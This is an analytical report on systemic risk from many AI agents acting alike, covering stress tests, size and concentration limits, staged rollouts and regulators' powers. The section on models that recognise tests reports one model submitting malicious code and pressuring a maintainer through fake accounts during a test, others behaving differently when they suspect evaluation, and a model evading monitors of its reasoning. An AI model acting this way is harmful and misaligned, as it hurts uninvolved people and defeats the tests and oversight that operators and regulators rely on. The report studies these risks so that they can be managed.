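The tests described so far examine each bank separately. In a system-wide exercise, regulators ask many firms what they would do in the same crisis, then work out whether the firms could all do it at the same time.

Suppose five pension funds each need £2 billion in cash during a crisis, and each plans to borrow it from the same bank. Every fund passes its own stress test. But the bank will lend only £4 billion in total, so the funds have to raise the other £6 billion by selling bonds. Their sales lower bond prices, which leaves other investors short of cash. In a second round, the organisers tell everyone about the lower prices and the refused loans, and ask again what they would do.

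The Bank of England ran the first British exercise of this kind with about 50 banks, insurers, funds and other firms, and published its conclusions in November 2024. The firms' plans conflicted. Funds expected to borrow more against their government bonds than the banks said they would lend, and enough firms planned to sell corporate bonds that the market for them could have seized up. No test of a single firm would have revealed either problem. As a result of the exercise, the Bank is exploring changes to the market for borrowing against government bonds, according to its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) for July.

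The method's weakness is that firms only say what they would do. A fund manager who promises to keep their assets through a crisis may still sell when it comes. Collecting and combining the answers also takes months, so the organisers can run only a couple of rounds.

### What Parliament asked for and what the Bank has done

The House of Commons Treasury Committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services*, published on 20 January 2026, criticised British regulators for waiting to see what AI would do. The committee wanted the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority to run AI-specific stress tests to prepare firms for market shocks set off by automated systems, according to Insurance Journal's *Britain Needs ‘AI Stress Tests’ for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say* (2026).

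Breeden (2026) replied for the Bank on 1 April in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, agreeing that stress tests were valuable for understanding AI but not committing the Bank to a dedicated one. According to the letter, Bank staff were analysing how AI investment and adoption might affect the economy and markets, so that the Bank's broader stress tests would cover a wide range of outcomes. They were also adding AI scenarios to cyber and operational tests, and were already working on the simulations of trading agents that Breeden later described in Sintra.

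Most of the exercises that followed concern AI as a cause of trouble for firms, and not agents that act alike:

| Exercise | Timing | What goes wrong | Does it test how AI agents act together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second system-wide exercise, on private markets | Due to end in 2027 | A deep recession, with a fall in the value of AI companies | No |
| Industry simulation | October 2026 | Disruption at a global cloud provider | No |
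| Exercise for financial authorities | December 2026 | Several incidents involving advanced AI at once | No |
| Cyber and operational resilience stress test | 2027 | Disruption related to advanced AI | Not in the plans announced so far |
| Project Logos | Launched in June 2026 | Fund-managing agents face stress in a simulated market | Yes |

Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the 2027 operational test will examine how firms respond to AI-related incidents and restore their services. This priority is reasonable because 88 percent of the financial firms surveyed expected advanced AI's cyber abilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years. The July report says such tests will probably have to give more weight to many firms failing at once and to faults that spread through shared technology suppliers. Firms share these exposures,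 so regulators could still learn something useful about fleets from the test.

The Bank may go further and base its next system-wide exercise on turmoil caused by AI. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026), a Bloomberg report from October, quotes unnamed people who said this was one option, though the Bank had not decided. Even that exercise could be about a collapse in technology shares, with no agents involved.

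Project Logos comes closest to what the committee asked for. According to BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), it will compare fund managers that run on language models with others that follow fixed rules, and look for conditions that strengthen or weaken correlated decisions. A project summary, also titled *Project Logos*, adds that researchers will examine how agents amplify stress and explore ways to influence their behaviour. The partners plan to produce a proof of concept and have not yet published results. Almost a year after the committee's report, the Bank has several AI exercises under way but no findings on whether a fleet would make a crisis worse.

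The need for findings may be growing. The Bank of England's November 2026 *Financial Stability Report* says recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of interacting agents.

### A model that recognises the test

A bank knows when its supervisor is testing it, but it cannot switch to a different set of loans for the test. An AI agent can behave differently from one hour to the next, so a test is informative only if the agent acts as it would in real use.

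The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, ran into this problem after a test went wrong in July 2026. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which had internet access, submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person who ran it. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes how the institute later replayed the scenario. Newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were in a test, so they may be safer, better at spotting tests, or both.

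In the replays, telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real person with no part in the test did not make it attack less. This is evidence against the simple explanation that it originally attacked because it did not believe the scenario was real. Disbelief may explain less of what models do in tests than one might expect.

Testers often check the reasoning a model writes before it acts for remarks that it suspects a test, but finding none proves little. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), quotes OpenAI's finding that its November model, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated. OpenAI also found that in some tests the model was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

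The effect on a stress test could be large. Suppose an agent takes a harmful action in 10 percent of real emergencies but in only 1 percent of those it believes are tests, and that it recognises 80 percent of tests:

measured rate = 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%

The test would understate the danger by a factor of more than three. Testing more agents would not help if they all ran on the same model, because they would tend to recognise the same tests. A tester could count only the runs in which the agents showed no suspicion of being tested, but this would not exclude runs in which they were suspicious without saying so.

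Making the test more realistic helps, but it can be dangerous. Agents in a sealed environment may notice that it has no real customers. Connecting them to real systems avoids this, but they can then do real damage, as the July test showed. A compromise is to give copies of the agents a live feed of events and record the actions they choose without carrying them out. The agents would still see that nothing changed after they acted, so this works better for a single decision than for a crisis that unfolds over hours.

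Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, argues that agents can learn how people think and respond, but people may be unable to understand how agents reach decisions, and no outsider can verify an agent's objectives. If so, a fleet could pass every test and still pursue aims that its operator would reject. The argument is theoretical, and a stress test can measure how much money agents move without establishing their objectives. Still, the argument suggests that regulators should not treat a pass as proof that the agents share their operator's aims. Brunnermeier recommends keeping parts of the market where people can take over, and a test could check whether they would be able to.

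### What testing one agent leaves out

An agent that behaves honestly in every test may still cause trouble when many similar agents act at once. Suppose a flood hits a region with 40 small hospitals, and an agent at each one has to find beds elsewhere for five patients. Tested alone, each agent correctly picks the nearest large hospital, which has 30 free beds. In the real flood, all 40 agents pick it, and 200 patients arrive. Like the pension funds that planned to borrow from one bank, each agent has a plan that works only if few others have the same plan.

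Companies may not be able to find such conflicts before they deploy their agents. Reed and colleagues point out that some risks come from how components built by different firms interact, and appear only when a customer uses the finished system. An agent's behaviour can also drift as it gathers experience, so fresh copies may behave differently from the agents in use. Testers should therefore copy the agents' memories and settings as well as the model.

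Nagaraj and Lee use two calculations to connect the behavior of single agents to that of a fleet. One builds up from the individual agents, and the other projects the effect of a stress on the whole fleet. They compare the results to check whether the first calculation is sufficient. If tests of single hospital agents predicted no delays but a test of all 40 showed 170 patients without beds, the single-agent tests would be inadequate. However, the numbers in the models are illustrative, and Nagaraj and Lee call fitting the models to data from real agents the central open problem.

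### The advantage of copies

Unlike a bank supervisor, someone who tests software agents can run the same crisis twice, by saving the agents' state before the first run and restoring it before the second. If the tester changes one thing in the second run and repeats the comparison enough times to average out chance, the difference between the runs is good evidence of what the change did. This kind of test records what the agents do, whereas the Bank of England's 2024 exercise relied on what firms said they would do.

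Repetition is necessary because an agent built on a language model may act differently when it faces the same situation twice. It also helps to find rare disasters. If a disaster has probability p in each run, the chance of seeing none in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives a simple rule:

runs needed ≈ 3 / p

A thousand runs without a disaster would show, with 95 percent confidence, that the chance per run is below about 0.3 percent. Ruling out a chance of one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 such runs.

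This can be expensive. If 1,000 agents each make 50 decisions in a run, at one cent per decision, a run costs $500 and 30,000 runs cost $15 million. Researchers can save money by using simple programs that imitate the model, as Wang and Saxena did. But these programs can only reproduce behaviour that the researchers recorded, and a stress test is partly meant to find surprising behaviour.

The calculation also does not cover events outside the scenario. Thirty thousand runs of a recession with falling interest rates would not have revealed Silicon Valley Bank's problem. Spreading the runs over many different crises is usually better than repeating one until the estimate is very precise.

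A tester also can't reproduce how the people around the agents would behave. Business Quarter reports that in the survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, about 80 percent of respondents to the full questionnaire used agents to support decisions that people still controlled. In a crisis, those people might approve every suggestion to save time, or reject them all. A test that assumed careful review would miss this, so some runs need real employees working under time pressure, and only a few such runs are possible.

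### What a credible test would vary and measure

A fleet test should vary the possible causes of correlated behaviour one at a time and in combination. Otherwise, an operator may learn that its agents acted together but not what to fix.

| What to vary | Two settings to compare | What a difference would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Model | One model, or four from different companies | The shared model contributes to the harm |
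| Information | One news source, or several independent ones | Shared data contributes |
| Automatic rules | The same thresholds, or varied ones | Shared rules contribute |
| Contact between agents | Messages allowed, or blocked | The agents' reactions to one another contribute |

These four choices produce 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 versions of the fleet, so running each version 100 times takes 1,600 runs per scenario. The tester needs all 16 versions because one cause can hide the effect of another. For example, if agents with the same rule all sell at the same moment, changing the model may appear to make no difference until the tester also varies the rule.

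The scenarios should include true bad news, false news, a faulty model update and the sudden loss of a provider, since a fleet that copes with one may fail in another. Some should also include an attacker. Nagaraj and Lee distinguish an accident, which happens at a random time, from an attack, in which someone chooses the moment and the target. A fixed script cannot represent an attacker who changes tactics after a failed attempt, so the tester would need a person or another AI agent to play that part.

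A reverse test suits software especially well. The operator of a payment fleet could define failure as sending $5 million to the wrong accounts within ten minutes. A search program would try thousands of combinations of false invoices, delays and outages, and report the mildest one that led to the failure. But the program could search only among the kinds of events that someone gave it.

For each run, the tester should record the largest number of agents that act within a minute, because a daily total could hide a rush. The tester should also measure how correlated the agents' decisions are in calm and in stress, and record how long staff take to notice the problem and stop the fleet, and how long the backlog then takes to clear.

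Agents that act alike may all be right, so the tester also has to measure the damage they cause and compare it with the damage from a fleet of the same size whose members decide independently. If one run in 1,000 ended in irreversible harm, the operator should treat that run as a failure, even though the average loss might look small.

The test should reproduce an ordinary week before anyone relies on its crisis results. If 5 percent of the real agents sell on a typical day but 15 percent of the simulated ones do, either the simulation is wrong or the agents are treating it as a test. A better check is to publish a prediction, then compare it with what the agents do in a real shock, such as a provider's outage or a sharp fall in the market. Until the test has passed that check, its results are more useful for comparing designs than for setting the exact size of a reserve.

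A standard test for every company would make results easy to compare, but it could repeat the problem Bernanke saw in banking. If one model passed at a lower cost than the others, many companies would choose it, and the test would make their agents more alike. Regulators could limit this by changing some scenarios every year and keeping them secret until the test. After fleets had passed individually, regulators could also run the crisis again with copies of all of them in one simulation.

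## Would limits on size and concentration reduce the common exposure?

Limits can make AI agents safer by capping in advance how much damage one agent, one owner or one model can do, whereas a stress test can only show that too many agents would fail together. In finance, the case is strongest for automatic checks that reject an order before it reaches the market, and weakest for the idea that caps on traders' holdings calm prices. Similar checks would suit AI agents if they count all of an owner's agents together. Forcing companies to use several models costs more and would help mainly when a single model fails.

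### Three limits for three failures

Position limits are meant to keep any one trader from getting big enough to control a price. Someone who sells wheat futures must deliver wheat on a set date or buy back the contract. If one trader has bought contracts for 30 million bushels and the warehouses hold only 20 million, the sellers can't all deliver, and the trader can charge them almost anything to buy back their contracts. A cap of 3 million bushels per trader would prevent this, unless several traders worked together.

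Large-exposure limits protect a lender from the collapse of a borrower. Under the Basel rules, a bank may generally have no more than 25 percent of its Tier 1 capital, the most reliable kind, at stake with one borrower. A bank with $10 billion of Tier 1 capital could therefore lose $2.5 billion if a borrower collapsed and still survive. Banks must treat two companies as one borrower if the failure of one would probably bring down the other.

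Pre-trade checks catch mistakes before an order reaches the exchange. Software compares each order with preset limits on price, size and the firm's total exposure, and rejects any order that breaks a limit. The checks are mainly valuable for their speed, because a faulty program can do enormous damage before a supervisor receives the day's report on traders' positions.

### Silver and nickel

The best-known argument for position limits comes from the silver market. In 1979 Nelson Bunker Hunt and William Herbert Hunt, heirs to a Texas oil fortune, bought silver and silver futures until they and their partners controlled well over 100 million ounces. The price rose from about $6 an ounce at the start of 1979 to nearly $50 in January 1980. That month Comex, the main New York exchange for silver, capped traders' holdings and then allowed only trades that closed existing positions. By late March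 silver was below $11, the Hunts could not meet their brokers' demands for cash, and banks had to arrange a $1.1 billion loan.

Comex imposed its cap when the Hunts already held enormous positions. A cap in force from the start would have kept those positions smaller. Imposing one late can push a large holder to sell into a falling market. Nobody can say how much the cap contributed to the crash, because interest rates were also very high and Comex had made it more expensive to hold silver with borrowed money.

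The 2022 nickel crisis shows what can happen when an exchange sees only part of a position. Early that year, a Chinese producer, Tsingshan, had bet heavily on a lower price, mostly through private contracts with banks. When the price rose, the rush to cover such bets drove it up further. On 8 March it passed $100,000 a tonne, more than doubling within hours while only junior staff were on duty at the London Metal Exchange. The exchange cancelled $12 billion of trades, according to Insurance Journal's *UK Watchdog Fines London Metal Exchange Over Handling of 2022 Nickel Crisis* (2025), and kept its nickel market closed until 16 March.

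A stricter cap on holdings at the exchange would have missed most of this bet. In a 2026 review of commodity rules, the European Commission notes that exchanges could not see the large private positions behind the crisis. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority has since decided to let exchanges ask traders about a wider range of private contracts. It considered making traders report all these contracts routinely but concluded that this would be too burdensome.

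### Do position limits calm prices?

Economists still disagree about this. Conaway (2016), in *Statement on the Commodity Futures Trading Commission Position Limits Literature Review*, published an unfinished review by the American futures regulator's economists, who found respectable researchers on both sides and no conclusive study.

Many American farm futures have had limits since 1938, so researchers have no modern market without limits to compare them with. Researchers also can't reliably use the data to separate speculators from businesses that are protecting themselves against price changes. An airline that buys more fuel futures than it needs is partly betting on the price, but all its contracts may appear in the data as protection.

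The answer also depends on the method. Studies tend to find no harm when they test whether changes in speculators' positions come before price changes, and some harm when they test whether positions and prices move together, though a third cause, such as a growing economy, could be driving both. But the review found general agreement that speculators usually reduce price volatility, so a limit that drives them away could increase it. The EU found its first version of the rules too restrictive and loosened them in 2021.

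The European Commission is satisfied with the looser version. In the main European gas contract, some traders came close to their limits, but their positions always fell before exceeding them. The ten largest traders' share of purchased contracts dropped from about 50 percent in July 2022 to about 35 percent at the end of 2024. However, July 2022 was in the middle of an energy crisis, and the share might have fallen as the crisis passed even without limits.

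The better argument for position limits is that they stop one trader from dominating a market. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA proposes amendments to MiFID II commodity derivatives regime* (2020) reports that the EU's securities regulator took this view, although most of those it consulted thought that limits alone did little for market integrity. Position limits are a poor defence against correlated behaviour, because a thousand traders can each stay far below the limit and still crash the price by selling together.

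### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

The evidence for pre-trade checks is more direct. In November 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted the market access rule, which requires brokers to block erroneous orders and orders that would exceed preset financial limits. Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in American shares, had to comply from July 2011. A year later it made one of the most expensive software errors in financial history.

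In late July 2012, Knight Capital began installing new order-routing software on eight servers, a few at a time. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician missed one server and nobody checked. That server still contained a function Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused the switch that had once turned it on. When customers' orders arrived on 1 August, seven servers handled them correctly. The eighth kept sending orders to the market because it did not register when it had bought or sold enough.

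In 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. It ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. Getting out of these positions cost it more than $460 million.

A $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted trades piled up could have stopped this, but Knight had never connected the limit to the software that sent orders. The positions reached $6.65 billion, over 3,000 times the limit. If they grew at an even pace, they passed $2 million in under a second. Senior staff watched the account grow on a screen that did not display the limit or sound an alarm. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had also sent 97 emails that mentioned the error, and nobody acted on them.

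The rule had been in force for a year, so a legal duty to have controls did not ensure that they worked. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the SEC's first case under the rule. Some brokers still have related weaknesses. *Market Access Rule*, published by FINRA, which oversees American brokers, criticises firms that rely on several separate controls and never look at the total. For example, some fail to add up the messages one customer sends through different connections. Regulators cannot easily count the disasters that pre-trade checks have prevented, because a blocked order has no effect on the market for them to study.

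### Limits for one agent and for a whole fleet

Operators could apply similar limits to AI agents:

| Limit | Failure it addresses | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Spending, permissions and request rate of each agent | One agent makes a mistake or falls under an attacker's control | Many agents that each stay within their limits |
| Total for all agents under one owner | A fault spreads through a company's fleet | The same mistake at many companies |
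| Share of a fleet that changes at once | A faulty update | Faults that appear slowly or were there already |
| Share of a critical service that runs on one model | One model fails | Errors that different models have in common |

The simplest limit applies to a single agent. A purchasing agent might be allowed to spend up to $1,000 a day, send up to ten requests a minute, and read the supplier list but not change it. If an attacker takes over that agent, the company loses at most $1,000 a day.

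However, 50,000 agents with the same limit can spend $50 million in a day without any of them exceeding it:

50,000 agents × $1,000 = $50 million

If the agents share a model, one bad update could make them all spend at once, so the company also needs a limit for the whole fleet. If the agents together normally spend $400,000 a day, a fleet limit of $1 million leaves room for a busy day and cuts the worst case by 98 percent. The company could get the same total by lowering each agent's limit to $20, but then no agent could buy anything that costs more.

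A fleet limit works only if the software sets money aside before each payment goes out. Suppose $1,000 of the day's budget remains and 500 agents check it in the same second. Each finds $1,000 available, and together they may spend $500,000. Knight made a similar mistake because its position limits ignored orders sent but not yet completed. A fleet limit also creates a common exposure, because every agent depends on the same counter. A few faulty agents could use up the budget and stop all the others, which is a good reason to keep the individual limits as well.

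Permissions add up in the same way. If each agent may delete 100 records an hour, the fleet may delete 5 million. A dollar limit would not count these deletions. Because the harm may be irreversible, it is safer to withhold the permission, as Nagaraj and Lee recommend. For example, agents could mark records for deletion, and a separate system could delete them a week later if nobody objected.

To enforce any of these totals, an owner has to know which agent did what. OSFI's *FIFAI II* describes a workshop that Canadian regulators held in October 2025 with financial firms and other experts. Participants compared the dangers of AI agents to those of a rogue trader and suggested similar precautions. One suggestion was to give every agent its own digital identity. Another was to run an agent that oversees others on a different model from theirs, so that it is less likely to share their mistakes.

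Limits also tend to loosen over time. An operator may raise one for a busy weekend and forget to lower it. FINRA recommends that brokers approve and document such increases, and then return the limit to its original value. Software can reset agents' limits automatically.

Even a well-enforced fleet limit covers only one owner's agents. If 1,000 companies each let their agents move $1 million a day, those agents can move a combined $1 billion a day. Only someone who sees many companies' payments, such as a bank or a payment network, could limit that total. The evidence for all these limits comes mostly from trading software like Knight's, because companies publish little about how often their agents hit spending or permission limits, or what happens when they do.

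### Limiting how many agents change at once

Agents that have run safely for months can all become faulty at once if their operator updates them together. A staged release reduces this risk by updating a few agents first and the rest later. Like a position limit, it caps exposure, in this case by limiting how many agents a faulty update reaches at first.

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent new threat-detection settings to its customers all at once rather than in stages, and crashed millions of Windows devices (The Hacker News, 2024). The settings told CrowdStrike's software to compare 21 pieces of data, but the software supplied only 20, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). Computers crashed when the software tried to read the missing one. The mismatch dated from a version released in February, but it did no harm for five months because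 no earlier settings had actually used the 21st item.

CrowdStrike had treated such settings as less risky than new software, and TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* explains that they had not gone through the same internal tests and reviews. Operators of AI agents could easily make the same assumption. A new instruction, tool or data source may seem minor next to a new model, but it can expose a weakness the model already had, so operators should roll out these changes in stages too.

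After the July failure, CrowdStrike began sending new settings to a small test group first, then to larger and larger groups. It waits between steps to see how the computers respond, and reverses the change if something goes wrong. This would probably have contained the failure, since the computers crashed soon after receiving the update. Customers can also choose when and where to install new settings. CrowdStrike described these changes less than three weeks after the failure, too early to show how well they work.

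When an operator updates an agent fleet in stages, the length of each wait between stages is crucial. Suppose an operator updates 1 percent of 50,000 agents at noon, 10 percent by one o'clock, half by two and all of them by three. If staff notice a fault after 20 minutes, it has reached 500 agents. If they notice it after 90 minutes, it has reached 5,000. A fault that shows up only in the month-end accounts reaches all 50,000.

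Operators also have to wait longer to catch rare faults. By the rule for stress tests, an operator must observe about 30,000 tasks to be 95 percent sure of seeing a fault that affects one task in 10,000. If the first 500 agents each complete 20 tasks an hour, reaching that number takes three hours.

The first group should also be spread across different customers and locations. If it included every agent at one hospital, a fault that affected only 1 percent of the fleet could still shut down that hospital's service.

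Staging updates has its own risks. Knight installed its new software in stages, and the failure came from the server that still had the old version. When staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the other seven servers, those servers began making the same error. An operator who stages updates needs to check which version each agent is running and test the rollback as carefully as the update.

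A slow release can also be dangerous when the update fixes a security hole, because attackers may exploit the hole while most agents are still waiting. CrowdStrike sends out its settings quickly for this reason. In an emergency, an operator could shorten the waits but still try the update on a few agents first, since even ten minutes would be enough to catch a fault that crashes everything.

### Should any service depend on one model?

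A few companies supply most of the models that agents could use. One provider had 80.5 percent of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026. Kohli also cites a 2025 estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that three providers received 88 percent of businesses' spending on models. The sum of squared market shares was 0.66 for chatbot use and about 0.28 for business spending. The business market is therefore about as concentrated as one with between three and four equal providers.

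These figures measure chatbot use and spending, not what agents do. They also don't show which services depend on which model. Three providers could share a market equally while every hospital in one city used the same provider. A cap would make more sense for each critical service than for the whole market. For example, if no model could handle more than 40 percent of a city's emergency calls, the city would need at least three models.

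Regulators would have to apply the cap to models rather than vendors. Otherwise, a city could meet it by buying agents from three companies, even if all the agents ran on the same model. Regulators could adapt the large-exposure rule for connected borrowers and treat products that would fail together as a single supplier. Vendors would have to disclose which model they use.

Suppose each model has a 1 percent chance a year of a fault that disables everything running on it, and that the service divides its work equally among the models it uses:

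| Arrangement | Chance that at least part of the service fails | Chance that all of it fails |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 1% | 1% |
| Three models with unrelated faults | about 3% | one in a million |
| Three models that share half their risk | about 2% | about 0.5% |

The average loss is the same in every row. Using three models makes failures more frequent but smaller, and it nearly eliminates the chance of losing everything if the faults are unrelated. If half of each model's risk comes from a fault that affects all three, the chance of losing everything falls only by half. The last row may be closer to reality for bad decisions, since models from different companies often make the same mistakes. The middle row is probably a better guide for outages, which usually affect one provider at a time. Kohli's simulation fits this pattern, because using ten providers limited the harm from one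 corrupted provider but did not reduce ordinary sell-offs.

The drawbacks of a cap are more certain than its benefits. Suppose the best model makes mistakes in 2 percent of cases and the next two in 3 and 4 percent. A service that makes a million decisions a year would make 20,000 mistakes using only the best model, but 30,000 if it divided the decisions equally among the three. Its staff would also have to check the security of three suppliers instead of one, and each supplier might hold confidential data. If one model failed, the other two would each have to handle 50 percent more work, so the service would need to pay for spare capacity.

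Participants in the Canadian workshop doubted that regulators could just require companies to use different suppliers, because there are few suppliers and switching between them is hard. Asked to choose up to two ways to reduce dependence on outside suppliers, 27 percent of participants chose switching to alternative suppliers, while 52 percent chose new laws to regulate AI providers directly.

Regulation could increase concentration. Adrian, in *The IMF says stronger oversight, better data, and deeper coordination are needed*, warns that if supervisors favour a small set of approved AI providers, firms will become more dependent on the same ones. If a cap required each firm to use three models and supervisors had approved only three, every firm would use the same three.

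Many companies would get better value from a well-tested backup than from a strict cap. A company could give 90 percent of its work to the best model and 10 percent to a second one, so that staff know the second one works and can switch to it during an outage. This costs much less than an equal split but gives little protection against a subtle error in the main model, because the error could still affect 90 percent of decisions until someone noticed. A strict cap is easier to justify for emergency calls than for an online shop, because a city could redirect a third of its calls if one model failed but would have nowhere to send all of them.

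## Who could apply the tools?

Financial regulators' tools work because firms need licences, must report what they do and use exchanges that can halt trading, and because a central bank can lend in a crisis. Most of these conditions still hold when a bank or broker uses AI agents, but few exist for agents in other industries. A city can require its emergency-call service to use several models because it runs the service, but nobody has similar authority over the agents of a thousand unrelated companies.

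| What the tools rely on | Agents at financial firms | Agents elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Licences | The firm needs one, but its model provider usually doesn't | No general licence for running agents |
| Mandatory reporting | Trades, large exposures and serious incidents | In the EU, serious incidents involving the most capable models |
| Power to halt | Exchanges can stop trading, and supervisors can restrict a firm | Nobody has a general power to pause many companies' agents |
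| Emergency lending | Central banks, mostly to banks | None |

Even inside finance, the licensed firm may not be the one that understands the agents. Regulators hold a firm responsible because they assume it knows its risks and can control them, but Reed and colleagues point out that much of the knowledge and control over an agent lies with the companies that built and adapted it. They would keep the bank primarily responsible but also give those companies duties, in proportion to what each knew and could have prevented. They also think that checking a firm's conduct afterwards becomes an ineffective way to manage the risk.

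Emergency lending would be the hardest tool to copy. A central bank can quickly create the money a bank needs during a run. A hospital whose agents have stopped needs another working model or trained staff, and no authority can create those overnight.

### Legal powers over AI providers

The European Commission has the strongest powers now in force. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Under Articles 91 to 93, it can demand documents, test a model, and require the provider to reduce a serious systemic risk, restrict the model's availability or withdraw it from the market. Under Article 101, it can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

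These powers could stop a fleet whose agents all run on one faulty model. But the Commission must investigate a provider before acting, so it would probably be too late to stop a rush that lasts minutes. Mehta adds that tools that laboratories build only for their own use remain largely outside the Act.

Under Britain's Financial Services and Markets Act 2023, the Treasury can designate a supplier to financial firms as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten the stability of the British financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England and the financial regulators can then set rules for the supplier's services to those firms, demand information, and order the supplier to do something or stop doing something. If it breaks the rules, they can restrict or ban its business with financial firms. An AI provider could qualify, but the regulators have these powers only over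 suppliers the Treasury has designated. When the House of Commons Treasury Committee reported in January 2026, a year after the detailed rules took effect, the Treasury had not designated any.

In the United States, similar powers have only been proposed. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Government evaluators would work inside AI companies, and the regulator could require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of the measures would take 18 months to start. Neither of the two federal agencies that Mehta suggests as coordinator can currently require laboratories to report AI incidents.

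All three would act mainly on AI providers. To vary the agents' selling rules, as Kohli recommends, a regulator would need authority over the brokers and advisers that choose those rules. Financial supervisors already have some of that authority.

### What supervisors are asking banks

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the major economies, but it can't make binding rules. On 10 June 2026 the FSB (2026) published a consultation on 12 "sound practices" for financial firms that use AI, with comments due by 22 July. The practices cover board oversight, risk assessment, the choice of models, data, human oversight and cybersecurity, according to Orrick's *Financial Stability Board publishes report on ‘sound’ AI practices for financial institutions* (2026). The FSB also asked whether the practices strike the right balance between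 AI in general and newer forms such as agents.

According to the consultation, people may find it difficult or impossible to override or remedy what an agent has done. PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Risk Catches Eye of Financial Stability Board* (2026) reports a suggestion to adapt human-resources controls and treat agents as "synthetic employees". For example, a bank might give each agent a manager and limited access, as it would a new trader.

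The FSB reasons that responsible adoption by individual firms reduces the risk to the whole system, but a bank could follow all 12 practices and still not know that its competitors' agents will sell on the same signal.

American regulators are also questioning banks one at a time. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026), a Reuters story of 13 October 2026, reports that three top regulators, including the Federal Reserve, had asked banks whether they used Chinese-developed technology and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. Reports that month that regulators were asking about quick shutdowns appear to come from this story. A Chinese summary published the same day, CFi.CN's *监管加紧围堵AI自主代理风险 银行金融稳定承压* (2026), names the other two regulators as the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC)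 and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. It says the regulators asked whether a bank can quickly shut down a system that is running on its own, but were mainly gathering information and had issued no binding new rules.

The question had been raised at least four months earlier. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) cites a Reuters report of 12 June that regulators had begun asking about AI in routine examinations. The version of that report in The Daily Record (2026) mentions "kill switches" and the need for clarity about who has authority to intervene.

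Banks may not be well prepared to shut down AI systems or report their failures. In a survey of 230 American banking professionals, 34 percent named kill-switch protocols as the area of AI risk in which their bank was least prepared, and 38 percent named reporting AI failures to regulators. The American Banker headline *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* adds the two figures together and overstates the result, because a bank can have a kill switch and still consider it a weak point.

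*AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reported in September that federal banking agencies had kept agents outside their guidance for much of the year. That autumn, the OCC (2026) published a framework under which its examiners may judge an agent by the harm it could do rather than by how advanced it is. A simple program that can start payments could therefore need stricter controls than a sophisticated model that only drafts documents. The framework also covers a bank's ability to contain a failure and recover from it.

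However, the OCC does not require a bank to add up the risk from all its AI systems. A bank that assessed fifty agents one by one could find each acceptable even if their combined authority was not. FINRA criticises the same mistake in brokers' trading controls. Examiners may also find it harder to act on what they learn. According to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee warned that recent policies had raised the threshold for criticising banks and could obstruct oversight of AI risks.

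### Measuring the total without seeing the parts

A regulator that questions one bank at a time can't see how many firms' agents are about to do the same thing. Christine Lagarde, the president of the ECB, said in Frankfurt that AI was testing regulators' ability to monitor risks that build up across many institutions (The Brussels Times, *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks*, 2026). Companies don't want to hand over their clients' trades, but Kohli proposes a way to measure how closely agents act together without anyone revealing those trades.

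Each investment platform divides every client's net trade for the day by that client's usual trade size, so that a millionaire doesn't count for more than a small saver. It then cuts off extreme values and adds up the results. Purchases and sales mostly cancel out if clients' agents act independently, but the sum is a large positive or negative number if they act together.

The platforms then combine their sums through secure aggregation, a form of encryption that reveals only the total. In a simplified version, each pair of platforms agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its sum and the other subtracts. Suppose A and B share the number 700, A and C share 300, and B and C share 150:

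| Platform | True sum | Secret numbers | Figure it sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | +700 and +300 | 1,040 |
| B | −10 | −700 and +150 | −560 |
| C | 25 | −300 and −150 | −425 |
| Total | 55 | 0 | 55 |

The figures the platforms send are meaningless on their own, but the secret numbers cancel out when the figures are added up. Before the supervisor sees the total, the protocol adds random noise so that nobody can work out from the total whether a particular client traded, a protection called differential privacy. At the strictest setting Kohli tested, one client's data can make any set of published totals at most about 1.65 times as likely, apart from a tiny allowance for exceptions.

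The supervisor knows how much noise to expect on average and can subtract its effect:

effective number = N² / (average squared total − variance of the noise)

N is the number of clients. With 1,000 independent clients, the squared total averages 1,000 before noise, so the effective number is 1,000. If the average correlation between clients' trades is 0.3, the squared total averages 300,700 and the effective number drops to 3.3. This matches the formula for the effective number of independent decision-makers.

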